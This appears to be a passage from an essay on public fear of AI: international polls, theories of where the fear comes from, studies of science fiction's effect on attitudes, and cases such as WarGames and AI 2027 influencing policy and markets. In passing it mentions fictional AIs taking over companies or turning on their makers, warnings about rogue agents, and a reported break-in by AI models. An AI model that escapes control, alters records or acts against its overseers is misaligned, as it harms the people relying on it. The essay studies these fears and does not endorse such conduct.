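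Most voters who think extinction is likely don't treat AI as a priority. Of the 3,008 people in Jain's poll, only 6 per cent named AI as one of their two most important issues. Of all voters, 25 per cent thought extinction was likely but did not name AI, and only about 2 per cent thought so and did name it. Some of the 25 per cent may have answered without much thought. Others may see no point in worrying about something they can't affect, and the powerlessness that Cave and colleagues found in Britain would make that more common.

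Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, showed this attitude when he spoke to the Associated Press. He brought up *The Terminator* himself, adding, "People relate to that", and said of AI, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". But his main concern was that self-driving trucks would replace him.

Many people share that concern. According to Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), in March 70 per cent of Americans expected AI to reduce job opportunities, up from 56 per cent in April 2025, while 7 per cent expected an increase. Fewer people worry about their own jobs. In the Western countries covered by YouGov's *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans*, 45 to 66 per cent thought AI would destroy more jobs than it created, but 16 to 27 per cent of workers were worried about their current job.

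The stories about ordinary software rarely deal with unemployment, which is one of the public's most common fears about AI. Recent scenarios such as Citrini's memo are exceptions. ELOPe, P-1 and the Throng all depend on people to provide their hardware. A program without a body makes a better plot if it has to work through people, so writers have a reason to keep their human characters employed.

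### Where people worry most

Feelings about AI differ widely between countries, so researchers can use these differences to test explanations of the fear. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) covers 32 countries. Almost as many people said AI made them nervous as said it made them excited, and often the same people felt both. On average, people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about products that use AI, and people in Europe and North America were more nervous about AI.

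Other international surveys show a similar pattern. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that in 34 of the 37 countries Gallup surveyed in 2026, more adults expressed positive feelings about AI than negative ones. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports that people in wealthy countries with many daily users tend to fear more for the future, which Gallup calls the "Paradox of the Worried West". A year earlier, Pew found that half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, a share matched only in Italy among the 25 countries studied. The figures were 16 per cent in South Korea and 19 per cent in India, according to Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025).

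South Korea is rich, so wealth can't be the whole explanation. The difference isn't simply between East and West either, because English-speaking countries are more negative about AI than much of Europe. According to Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets*, 50 per cent of Americans and 46 per cent of Britons said that AI already harms society, compared with 35 per cent in continental Europe. More than 40 per cent of respondents in Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary gave a neutral answer about AI's merits or said they didn't know.

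Fear for jobs varies less between countries. In a Pew survey of 37 countries, pessimism about AI's effect on work was widespread even though views of AI in general were mixed (Lippert, 2026, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*). Most of the questions in international surveys concern products, jobs or overall feelings rather than loss of control, so they are only an indirect guide to whether people in Seoul and Chicago would react differently to a machine like ELOPe.

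### Where might the fears come from?

Cave and Dihal argue that each fear is tied to a hope, because the conditions that would fulfil the hope also make the bad outcome possible. Their survey offers some support, since people had heard of ease and obsolescence about equally often, and the same was roughly true of gratification and alienation. Ipsos also found that the same person is often both excited and nervous, which fits this view.

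The theory also fits many of the stories. People want a logic that can answer anything, and Joe tells them how to poison a spouse. But Cave and Dihal trace the fear of an uprising to the desire for dominance, by which they mean the hope that AI will provide military strength. This fits Colossus and Skynet, whose makers wanted to win or prevent wars. The characters in *Avogadro Corp*, *Silicon Valley* and *Mrs. Davis* don't seek dominance. They want better emails, a faster network and more satisfied restaurant customers, respectively, and they get a machine with power over them. The theory puts the hope for ease and the fear of an uprising in different pairs, but in these stories one leads directly to the other. The theory doesn't explain the differences between countries either, since people everywhere would presumably like an easier life. Cave and Dihal based it on English-language Western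 stories, and the survey report warns against extending its results to the rest of the world.

The political scientist Isabella Hermann argued in a 2021 article that it is a mistake to take fictional AI literally. She said science fiction is drama for a human audience, and its machines are humanlike or autonomous because the drama requires it. She reads them as metaphors for the human condition and for social and political conflicts. She thinks reading them as forecasts distracts people from what governments and companies already do with AI, such as surveillance, scoring and discrimination.

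*The Fear Index* fits this reading well. Harris published it three years after the 2008 financial crisis, and VIXAL does what many people thought bankers had done, making a fortune from other people's panic and ignoring the staff whose job was to limit risk. *Avogadro Corp* can be read as a satire of offices where decisions arrive by email and nobody asks who made them. Some poll results also support Hermann. More Americans fear people who misuse AI than fear autonomous agents, and three-quarters have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. If fear of AI is partly distrust of whoever runs it, it should be lower where people trust those in charge. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that people in Southeast Asian countries are consistently the most optimistic about AI and also the most confident that their own governments can regulate it. The two attitudes could have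 a common cause, though, such as rapid economic growth.

Hermann's account is weaker where the plot depends on how the software works. One could replace HAL with a human officer under contradictory orders and keep most of the story. But PiperNet breaks encryption as a by-product of making files smaller, which no person would do by mistake. Hertling invites readers to check his plot by listing its real and invented technologies. In stories like these, the literal reading is at least part of what the writer intended. A story about an email tool with too much access is also hard to separate from the corporate conduct Hermann wants people to watch, now that such agents exist.

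A third explanation is that the fear comes from older stories. Isaac Asimov coined the term "Frankenstein complex" for the fear that an artificial creature will turn on its maker. Many commentators believe that Westerners inherit this fear from *Frankenstein*, the golem legend, and a religious tradition in which only God may create life. They often contrast the West with Japan, where objects can have spirits in Shinto belief and Astro Boy, the best-loved robot of post-war comics, is a hero.

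Religion and old myths don't fully explain who fears AI. International polls do find nervousness in Europe and North America and excitement in Asia, but Latin America, which is largely Christian, is on the excited side. Within the West, continental Europeans are less worried than Americans and Britons, even though the most famous version of the golem legend is set in Prague, Čapek's robots were Czech, and Victor Frankenstein is from Geneva. Ancient myths also can't account for quick changes. American liberals and conservatives grew up with the same myths, but between 2023 and 2026 the share of liberals who were concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42 to 61 per cent, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44.

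Goethe's poem "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" (1797) is a much closer model for accidental superintelligence than *Frankenstein*. Victor Frankenstein spends two years trying to create life, whereas the apprentice only wants to avoid a chore. He enchants a broom to fetch water for a bath but, like David Ryan, doesn't say how much is enough. He then finds that he has forgotten the word that stops the broom, and when he splits it with an axe, both halves go on carrying water.

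The simplest explanation is that people are afraid because the danger is real, and they have had reasons to think so. Quinnipiac conducted its September poll after public warnings about rogue AI agents, and the leaders of several AI companies had called for a slowdown that month. Expectations of job losses rose sharply between 2025 and 2026, as AI was rapidly getting better at office work. Amanda Gefter's argument against machines having a will to survive doesn't make these worries foolish, since people can fear careless companies, unemployment or a program like ELOPe without believing that software wants to live.

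Public fear of AI does not seem to depend only on evidence, since survey answers have not always changed when the evidence did. In March, 55 per cent of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives. In September, after a summer that included the break-in by OpenAI's models and the warnings that followed, 53 per cent did. Ipsos reports that attitudes worldwide moved suddenly between its 2022 and 2023 surveys, around the launch of ChatGPT, and have shifted little since. Evidence alone also would not explain why American liberals became more worried while conservatives did not, or why people in South Korea, who would be in as much danger from a superhuman machine as anyone else, are a third as likely as Americans to be mainly concerned.

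In 2019, 45 per cent of respondents to the British survey were already concerned that computers might become more powerful than people, when the best AI systems could not reliably hold a conversation. They cannot have been reacting to today's systems, but they may still have been right to worry, as Good and Turing had been decades earlier with even less evidence.

People's views on policy are fairly moderate. When Quinnipiac offered four options for what American AI companies should do, 47 per cent wanted them to slow down, and 30 per cent wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. The preference for slowing down is consistent with Jain's result that most voters did not think extinction was likely.

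## Does fiction make people more afraid of AI?

Many people fear AI, and many have watched films about killer machines, but the films may not have caused the fear. Fiction could also influence people without frightening them. A reader of *Avogadro Corp* might change their attitude and come to distrust email assistants. They might change their expectations and decide that a program like ELOPe will probably take over a real company one day. Or the novel might only help them picture such a takeover, whether or not they believe it will happen. These effects can occur separately, just as most adults can describe in detail how a vampire attacks although very few expect to meet one.

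### Science fiction fans and everyone else

In a 2020 US survey designed by researchers at the University of Delaware, 67 per cent of frequent science fiction viewers thought more should be done to develop AI, compared with 55 per cent of people who didn't watch the genre. If frightening films made people afraid of AI, we would expect frequent viewers to be less supportive than other people.

These figures don't show that *The Terminator* makes people fond of AI, because people choose what they watch. Someone who enjoys new technology may watch a lot of science fiction and also welcome AI, without any film having changed their mind. A gap in the other direction would not have shown that the film makes people afraid either, since a person who already worries about AI may seek out films about it.

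*Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022) analysed the same survey while adjusting for differences between respondents, including education, income, gender, politics and respect for scientific authority. The researchers also questioned 1,205 of the original 1,936 respondents again about six months later. After these adjustments, watching science fiction predicted neither how much people supported AI in March 2020 nor how their support changed by the autumn. Following technology news did predict a rise in support.

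Science fiction made a difference to support for AI only in combination with other habits. The table shows the level of support that Brewer and colleagues' analysis predicts for different kinds of people, on a scale from 0 (strongly opposed) to 4 (strongly in favour).

| Other habit | Doesn't watch science fiction | Watches it regularly |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't follow technology news | 2.33 | 2.40 |
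| Follows technology news regularly | 2.30 | 2.89 |
| Never talks about technology | 2.59 | 2.65 |
| Talks about technology regularly | 2.48 | 1.77 |

Fans who followed the news were keener on AI, while fans who often discussed technology with friends, family or colleagues were much less keen. Brewer and colleagues suggest that news coverage, which was mostly favourable at the time, made the menacing machines in films look exaggerated. People may have talked more about those machines because they are more exciting to discuss. Both explanations are guesses, because the survey didn't record which films people had seen or what they had said about them. Accounting for how being a fan combined with following the news or discussing technology also explained less than one additional percentage point of the variation in people's opinions.

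The survey also asked what first came to mind when people thought about AI. Eleven per cent mentioned science fiction, including 35 people who named *The Terminator* or Skynet and 15 who named *I, Robot* or its star, Will Smith. People who mentioned science fiction supported AI about as much as otherwise similar people who did not.

### Experiments with films and pictures

A randomised experiment assigns people to groups at random, so a difference between the groups can't be due to people's tastes. The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter published an early one in 2018 on whether science fiction influences political fact. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without a person deciding. Half were asked beforehand which science fiction films and series they had seen, including several about killer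 robots, and the other half were asked afterwards.

Young and Carpenter report on the politics site Good Authority that neither the reminder nor calling the weapons "killer robots" made a significant difference to the sample as a whole. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons than others, and the reminder strengthened their opposition. Most respondents raised moral or military objections, and few gave science fiction as a reason for their view.

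The result for heavy viewers is evidence that thinking about films can affect what fans say about weapons a few minutes later. The lack of a general effect is weaker evidence that films do nothing, because the experiment varied whether people were reminded of films, not whether they had watched them. If decades of films about killer robots had made all Americans a little warier, both halves of the sample would have been equally wary, and Young and Carpenter would have found no difference. Fans may also look more hostile here than in the Delaware survey because the questions were about weapons, and a person can be enthusiastic about AI but oppose arming it.

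*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment using pictures of AI, including some from films. All 1,936 respondents to the March 2020 survey took part. Everyone read a short definition of AI. Some also read that AI could improve lives and solve many of the world's problems, some read that it could disrupt lives and end humanity, some read both statements, and some read neither. Respondents also saw either no picture or one of three sets: the voice assistants Alexa and Siri, two friendly-looking household robots, or the Skynet logo with a Terminator and Ultron, the villain of a 2015 *Avengers* film.

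The frightening pictures had no clear effect by themselves, only in combination with the text. Support was lowest, at 2.22 out of 4, among people who read the warning beside Skynet and Ultron, and highest, at 2.70, among those who read the hopeful sentence beside Alexa and Siri. Bingaman and colleagues call the effect small and suggest that people may not have known what to conclude from the pictures without the text. Each person saw the material only once, which is much less exposure than watching a film, and Bingaman and colleagues recommend testing videos and repeated exposure.

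In an experiment from the mid-2010s, reported in *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues randomly assigned 56 students to watch one of two whole films from 2012. In *Robot & Frank*, a retired jewel thief with dementia befriends his care robot, uses it as an accomplice and eventually wipes its memory. The other film, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, follows journalists investigating a man who says he has built a time machine. The students filled in a questionnaire straight after the film and another about two weeks later.

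Students who had seen *Robot & Frank* had a clearer idea of what a care robot could do, by about one point on a five-point scale, and the difference was almost as large two weeks later. But they were not significantly more willing to use such a robot. Appel and colleagues argue that the film affected willingness indirectly, because students with a clearer idea of care robots were more likely to feel that the robots fitted their principles, and students who felt this were more willing to use one. The researchers accept that understanding a technology better may also put some people off, which could cancel out the benefit.

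The experiment was too small to settle the matter. The estimated effect on willingness was 0.16 points, with a margin of error of about half a point, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. It is also weak evidence about fear, since the robot is a sympathetic character. Appel and colleagues suggest that a film about technology as a dangerous result of human pride might make people more negative.

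### Do viewers expect what they see?

A film might change what someone thinks AI will do without changing their general opinion of AI. Nader, Toprac and colleagues surveyed 1,222 people in the United States in spring 2020 for *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (2022). From a list of things AI might be able to do, 624 people chose replacing human jobs and 228 chose taking over the world. Those who said they got information about AI from entertainment were no more likely than others to choose taking over the world.

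Whether people considered entertainment realistic about AI did make some difference. Among those who did, 24 per cent thought that AI could take over the world, compared with 19 per cent of those who considered it unrealistic. But the people who found it realistic were also more hopeful, and much more likely to say they could feel affection for an AI. Counting only those who took a side, 83 per cent of them were optimistic about the future of AI, compared with 64 per cent of the people who found entertainment unrealistic.

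People who found AI films realistic were less gloomy about AI, which is the opposite of what we would expect if films simply spread fear. One explanation is that these people think AI is very capable, so they find both a romance and an apocalypse believable. They may also have had different films in mind. Fifty-four per cent of respondents called the AI in *Her* realistic, compared with 35 per cent for the *Terminator* films. The survey can't show whether films changed people's expectations or whether people judged the films by expectations they already had.

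Nader and colleagues also showed clips from *Terminator 2* to discussion groups of film students, computer science students and university staff. Only one participant thought a doomsday was realistic, and this person said it would look nothing like the films. The participant suggested that a superintelligent AI that was "extremely stupid in another way" might destroy the world by accident while trying to optimise some product. This is almost the plot of a runaway-optimiser story, but the participant reached it by rejecting the Skynet scenario.

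All these surveys and experiments predate ChatGPT. In a literature review, Pintér (2026) concludes that science fiction gives people a frame of reference for thinking about AI, but that its influence depends strongly on context.

### Imagining a future without expecting it

For *Envisioning AI futures* (2026), Lilla Vicsek and Robert Pintér interviewed 60 students aged 19 to 23 at universities in Budapest. They interviewed 30 of them before ChatGPT appeared, between October 2021 and April 2022, and the other 30 afterward, between October 2024 and February 2025. None was studying science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and only 15 said they liked science fiction.

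The interviewers asked each student to imagine a very bad future involving AI and robots, and a very good one, without considering how likely either was. They asked separately what the student expected to happen. This let Vicsek and Pinter compare the futures students imagined with the ones they expected.

The students easily imagined bad futures. One described a burning world and a civil war between people and robots, then added that it probably came from a film whose title he didn't know. Another simply answered, "Like the Matrix!" About a third of the students used a film as shorthand in this way. They imagined uprisings, dictatorships run by machines, and people with nothing useful to do, as in *WALL-E* (2008), where humans on a spaceship have let robots do everything for them.

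Fifty of the 60 students mentioned science fiction without being asked about it. Only eight said it had not influenced them, and seven of those eight had also brought it up themselves. Students who avoided the genre knew its plots from jokes, the internet and other people. One said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it."

When the interviewers asked about a good future, most students had much less to say. They hoped for better healthcare, education and security but gave few details of how people would live. Many described a more convenient present, with robots that wash the dishes and houses that respond to spoken commands. Only a few students took anything hopeful from science fiction, and some of them relied on the pleasant scenes at the start of a film, before things go wrong. More than half said that the bad future was easier to imagine. One explained that a bad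 future has "more potential for drama or story" than a world where everyone is satisfied.

Vicsek and Pinter call this difference the "AI futures imagination gap". The gap did not lead most students to expect the worst. Only two thought science fiction was highly realistic, and six thought it was entirely unrealistic. Students typically thought that films take a real problem and exaggerate it enormously. They tended to place the darkest futures 100 to 200 years away, but thought household help from robots was achievable.

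These answers complicate Nick Bostrom's idea of good-story bias. The students were very familiar with futures that make good stories but thought most of them unlikely, and several said that film-makers needed conflict to attract an audience. They were already correcting for the bias, although the interviews can't show whether by the right amount.

A few students may even have overcorrected. They found films so relentlessly negative that they became more positive about AI, which Vicsek and Pinter call a boomerang effect. Vicsek and Pinter also point out that people may dismiss a real danger because it sounds like a film. Somebody who hears that an email assistant has altered company records might think of Skynet and stop listening. Fiction would then make people less afraid of AI than they ought to be.

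The students in the second wave relied less on films. Several in the first wave had used nothing more advanced than assistants such as Siri, which they didn't consider real AI. By 2024, many students had used ChatGPT or the image generator Midjourney, and they talked more about misinformation, lost jobs and unfair decisions by AI. Using these tools showed some students how much the films exaggerate, while others wondered what would come next if a chatbot could already hold a fluent conversation.

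Vicsek and Pinter conclude that personal experience partly replaced films as a source of ideas about AI. But the two waves involved different students, who had also lived through two years of heavy news coverage of AI. One conversation with a chatbot may not change much. Schmidt, Bersch and colleagues ran an experiment with 220 people in April 2023 and found that a short first chat did not change how participants felt about AI in general (*First interactions with generative chatbots shape local but not global sentiments*).

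It is also uncertain whether films cause the imagination gap. In the interviews, students used films to describe bad futures, but bad futures might be easier to describe anyway, because a disaster needs only one thing to go wrong, while a convincing good society needs an account of work, money, politics and family life. The interviewers could have checked this by asking the same students about a technology that rarely appears in films, such as new kinds of battery. If the gap were just as large for that technology, science fiction would not be the main explanation. The interview questions also mentioned robots, which may have reminded students of robot films.

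Vicsek and Pinter recommend backcasting, an exercise in which a group agrees on a future it wants and works backwards to find the steps to reach it. This should help if people lack examples of good futures, but less if good futures are hard to imagine.

None of the films the students named is like *Avogadro Corp*. The closest is *Her*, which features a consumer operating system. The students had plenty of material for imagining a war with robots but hardly any for imagining a program that achieves its goals through office email. The sample was small and not representative, so it can't show how common this pattern is, even among young Hungarians.

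### Warnings presented as fact

Isabella Hermann, Vicsek and Pinter, and several experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* all worry that stories of superintelligence distract people from the harm AI already does. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings of catastrophe have this effect. In three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, they showed some participants headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, others headlines about present problems such as discrimination and misinformation, and others headlines about its benefits.

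The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms. According to Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today's AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes*, participants remained much more worried about harms such as biased decisions and job losses, even after reading about threats to humanity's survival. People don't seem to have a fixed amount of worry to divide among dangers.

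*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments do not settle whether talk of catastrophe distracts institutions. A government with a limited budget or a newspaper with limited pages could neglect present harms in favor of catastrophe, even if its citizens or readers care about both.

Kestin and Soares (2026) studied a much longer warning in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. In March 2026 Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about his and Yudkowsky's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares talked for about 13 minutes, Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience then asked questions. Of the roughly 180 people present, 89 answered the same survey before and after the event.

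Survey respondents estimated how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, if companies could carry on largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. People who had previously heard only a little about the subject changed most, with nine of the 15 giving a higher estimate afterwards and none giving a lower one. Of the ten self-described experts, none gave a higher estimate and two gave a lower one.

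The event probably persuaded some people, but the survey is weak evidence of how much. The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and their typical estimate was already about 50 per cent before the talk. There was no control group who heard a different talk. Although the answers were anonymous, people may also have felt they should give a higher number after listening to Soares, who was the speaker and one of the two researchers.

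Both studies tested non-fiction. According to *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, Hoes summed up her results by saying that people put current threats ahead of "sci-fi doom", but her participants had read news headlines. Soares used an argument to try to persuade listeners. People reading a novel may be less critical because they don't feel that anyone is trying to persuade them, but they may also ignore its message because they know the writer made the story up.

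### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have tested the effect of a story in which ordinary software becomes superintelligent by accident. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes a similar design, in which AI experts are randomly assigned one of four texts to read, including a vivid depiction of the near future from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*. But that is an essay about companies that are trying to build powerful AI, and experts are not typical readers. *Media cultivation of public outlooks on artificial general intelligence* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines views of AI with broad, humanlike abilities, but it studies how those views correlate with what people watch and read, so it can't establish whether the media caused them.

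Results for Skynet may not apply to ELOPe. Appel and colleagues cite experiments by the psychologist David Rapp and others, in which readers used information from stories to answer questions about the real world. Readers did this less when the story's setting was fantastic than when it was everyday. A novel about an office email system might therefore change people's beliefs more than a film about a robot from 2029, even though far fewer people know the novel.

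A good experiment would randomly assign people to four groups, each of which would read one of the following:

- a story in which an email tool gradually takes over a company
- a story in which a military computer turns on its makers
- a factual article that explains how the email tool could do it, without characters or a plot
- an equally exciting story that has nothing to do with AI

Each group would need to read several texts of its type, or the result might depend on one especially good or bad story. Participants would read them over a few weeks, since a single short exposure had little effect in Bingaman and colleagues' experiment. The researchers would then measure attitudes, expectations and imagination separately.

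To measure attitudes, researchers could offer people a real email assistant and see whether they let it send messages without approval. For expectations, they could ask how likely particular events are, with separate questions about military systems and everyday products. For imagination, they could ask people to write down how AI might turn out badly and how it might turn out well, then have judges who don't know what each person read count the steps in each account. The researchers should repeat the questions six months later, ideally in what looks like an unrelated survey, so that people don't give the answers they think the researchers want.

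The groups would have to be large. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between two groups by the usual statistical standard, the number of people needed in each is roughly

n = 16 / d²,

where *d* is the difference between the groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual answers vary. The hopeful and frightening sentences in Bingaman and colleagues' experiment produced a difference of *d* = 0.17. An effect that small requires about 550 people in each group, or 2,200 in all who stay until the end. Appel and colleagues had about 28 people in each group, enough to reliably detect only a difference more than four times as large.

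If the email story and the factual article alarmed people equally, the alarm would come from the information rather than the storytelling. If readers of the email story could describe a takeover in more detail but didn't think it any likelier, they would resemble the students in Budapest. If the military story made people afraid of weapons but left them happy to trust an email assistant, Skynet would be a poor explanation for fear of ordinary software.

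Even this experiment would measure only the effect of one more story, because it could not undo the influence of growing up with *The Terminator*. People who don't know the Skynet plot would be hard to find for comparison, since even students who haven't seen the film know what happens in it.

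## Have the stories influenced real decisions and reactions to real events?

A story that barely changes the average opinion of a thousand people could still matter if it reaches one engineer or one president at the right moment. Several well-known anecdotes claim that this has happened. Some are based on what the people involved wrote or did at the time, and others on a single remark that journalists repeated.

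### Engineers who read science fiction

The computer worm is the best-documented case. John Shoch and Jon Hupp worked at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, where many of the more than 100 computers on the local network were idle at night. They wanted programs that could use the idle machines. *The "Worm" Programs* (Shoch and Hupp, 1982) begins with a passage about the tapeworm in John Brunner's *The Shockwave Rider*. It also mentions *The Blob*, a film about a creature that grows as it feeds, so Brunner was not their only model.

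A Xerox worm consisted of segments, each running on a different computer. To add a segment, an existing one sent requests to other computers, one at a time, to find one that was free. A computer that replied that it was free restarted and loaded a copy of the program from that segment. Ryan's P-1 forces its way into computers, but a Xerox worm could enter only those that accepted its request. Shoch and Hupp also left out the software the worm would have needed to write to anyone's disk.

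They had an accident anyway. One night they left a small worm running, and in the morning they found dozens of crashed machines. They suspected that one copy of the program had become corrupted. The worm kept loading itself onto new computers, crashing them and looking for replacements, and some of the computers were in locked rooms. Shoch and Hupp wrote that they imagined a scene from Brunner, with workers chasing the worm around the building. Brunner's authorities cannot remove the tapeworm without demolishing the network, but Shoch and Hupp were able to send out a message that stopped every worm. This left 100 dead machines.

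The two researchers had built in this command because they vaguely worried that something like this might happen. Brunner may have prompted the worry, since they quote one of his characters panicking about an unstoppable worm just before they tell the story. But they don't say so, and engineers often add an off switch without any prompting from fiction.

The link between Arthur C. Clarke's "Dial 'F' for Frankenstein" and the World Wide Web is much weaker. History of Information repeats a claim that Tim Berners-Lee credits the story as an inspiration, but the claim is second-hand and wrongly calls him the father of the internet, which is older than the Web. Berners-Lee's own account, *Weaving The Web* (1999), starts with a different text. He named his first Web-like program Enquire, after *Enquire Within upon Everything*, a Victorian book of advice on everything from removing stains to investing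 money. He had noticed the book as a child in his parents' house, and its title suggested a way into a world of information. Berners-Lee may have liked Clarke's story as well, but the anecdote doesn't identify anything he designed differently because of it.

### Two films at Camp David

In *WarGames* (1983), a teenager looking for computer games accidentally breaks into the computer of NORAD, the North American air defence command, and nearly starts a nuclear war. President Ronald Reagan watched the film at Camp David the day after it opened. *'WarGames' and Cybersecurity's Debt to a Hollywood Hack* (Kaplan, 2016) uses interviews and documents from the Reagan Library to reconstruct what happened next.

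The following Wednesday, Reagan met his advisers and 16 members of Congress to discuss arms talks with the Soviet Union. He put down his index cards and described the plot in detail, while some of the politicians tried not to smile. He then asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, "Could something like this really happen?" Vessey came back a week later and told him the problem was much worse than he thought. Reagan's question led to a series of studies, and 15 months later he signed a directive on the security of government computers.

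Vessey could answer quickly because a few specialists had known about the problem for years. Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, had written in 1967 that anyone with the right skills could break into a computer that many people shared remotely. Donald Latham, the Pentagon official who prepared Vessey's answer, knew that American spies were already breaking into Soviet and Chinese computers, and he expected others to do the same to the United States.

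Ware had also advised the film's writers, Lawrence Lasker and Walter Parkes. In 1980 they asked him whether a hacker could really reach NORAD's computer by telephone. He told them that the system was supposed to be closed, but that some officers had left a way in so they could work from home at weekends. Through the film, Ware's warning reached the president 16 years after he first wrote it down.

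The film explains the directive's timing better than its contents. The published text of the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984) does not mention *WarGames*. The policy replaced an earlier presidential directive and continued programmes begun under that directive. Congress soon overrode part of the new directive because Representative Jack Brooks objected to putting the National Security Agency, a spy agency, in charge of protecting civilians' computers.

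Members of Congress also screened *WarGames* while developing the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, according to Hack Curio's *Hacker Depictions*. The film drew politicians' attention to a real problem but focused it on young hackers, the more exciting part. Some members saw that these hackers were getting too much attention. The House Subcommittee on Transportation, Aviation and Materials' *Computer and Communications Security and Privacy* (1984) concluded that the greatest threat to computers came from the people authorised to use them.

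Reagan's question and his directive also dealt with only half of the film's plot, people breaking into computers. Neither dealt with what a computer might do by itself, although the film's NORAD computer controls the missiles, as Colossus does, and cannot tell a game from a war.

Forty years later, in October 2023, President Joe Biden signed an executive order that required leading AI developers to share safety test results with the government. Boak and O'Brien (2023), in *Biden signs executive order creating rules for artificial intelligence development*, reported for the Associated Press that he had also watched a film about a dangerous computer at Camp David. He saw *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning* one weekend with Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff. Reed said that if Biden had not already been concerned about AI, he "saw plenty more to worry about" in the film.

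The same article describes months of preparation. Biden's science advisers discussed AI at two meetings, his cabinet discussed it at two more, and he questioned technology executives and campaigners. He had seen fake pictures of himself and his dog, and had heard software imitate a voice from a three-second recording. The technology companies had already promised the White House to take safety measures.

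Other outlets mentioned the film but left out most of the meetings. Fortune (2023) reported that the Entity had "helped inspire" the order. In *How "Pop Culture Influencing Policy" Stories Can Be Wildly Exaggerated*, the political scientist Daniel Drezner collected six similar headlines and found that none of the articles reported anything about the order that Boak and O'Brien had not. Drezner teaches a class on popular culture and policy, so he would presumably like such stories to be true, but he calls the film's role "modest at best". He suspects that the fakes made more of an impression on Biden, while the film made more of an impression on Reed.

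Reagan's case is stronger because his question prompted the work that followed. Biden's staff were already working on the order when he watched the film, and nothing in the reporting connects a particular rule in it to the Entity.

### Scenarios in Washington and on Wall Street

Writers of scenario fiction hope to influence decisions, so it is less surprising when officials read their work. Eli Lifland told AXRP that he and his colleagues wrote *AI 2027* as a scenario partly because scenarios feel "more pressing or real" than abstract arguments and people are more likely to finish them.

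*AI 2027* reached the vice-president of the United States within weeks. In May 2025 the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat interviewed its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo. *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (Douthat, 2025) opened with a list of questions, including when Skynet would be fully operational. Later that month Douthat interviewed JD Vance, who said, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on." When Douthat asked whether the United States could pause if AI began to escape human control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause as well.

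Vance's comments show that he read *AI 2027*, but not that it changed his mind. American politicians had worried about competition with China long before it was published. Some critics took his answer as proof that the story had failed, because he seemed to have learned from it that a pause would be dangerous. Others were delighted that a vice-president would consider a pause at all. Neither interpretation is linked to any known decision by Vance.

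Vance called *AI 2027* a "paper", which is how its writers wanted people to treat it. In an interview with the writer Jasmine Sun, Kokotajlo answered the complaint that it is "just sci-fi" by saying that most fiction aims to entertain or to prove a point, whereas he was trying to predict what would happen.

Investors may have reacted more directly to a scenario. Citrini's memo about mass unemployment in 2028 came out on Sunday 22 February 2026, and American share prices fell the next day, with the Dow Jones index losing 1.7 per cent. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this may have been the first market dip "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction".

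The best evidence for a connection is the list of companies whose shares fell most. According to The Edge Singapore, DoorDash, American Express, KKR and Blackstone all lost at least 6 per cent, and others mentioned in the memo, such as Uber, Mastercard and Visa, lost 4 per cent or more. General bad news would be unlikely to affect a food delivery service and several payment companies especially badly.

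But investors had other reasons to sell that Monday. Semafor's *Viral AI thought experiment drives tech sell-off* (2026) also cites uncertainty about American tariffs. IBM's shares fell 13 per cent, their worst day since 2000, and Oninvest's *A new wave of soft-apocalypse and fears over duties* (2026) attributes this to new features that Anthropic had announced for Claude Code, its programming tool. The essayist and former trader Nassim Taleb had also just warned of bankruptcies among software companies. How much of the fall the memo caused remains unknown.

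*The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* describes itself in its preface as "a scenario, not a prediction", but investors didn't have to believe the memo to act on it. Someone who thought it was nonsense could still have sold Visa shares on Monday morning because other readers might sell first. Within days, the trading firm Citadel Securities published a rebuttal by its strategist Frank Flight, based on current economic data (Fortune, 2026). A large firm would be unlikely to answer a short story that its clients were ignoring.

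No story about ordinary software becoming superintelligent clearly changed a decision in any of these cases. Clarke's story about a telephone network is closest to the subject but has the weakest evidence of influence. The stories with better evidence of influence are about a computer worm that never becomes a mind, a teenager who breaks into a computer, and AI that takes people's jobs by working as intended.

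### A social network for assistants

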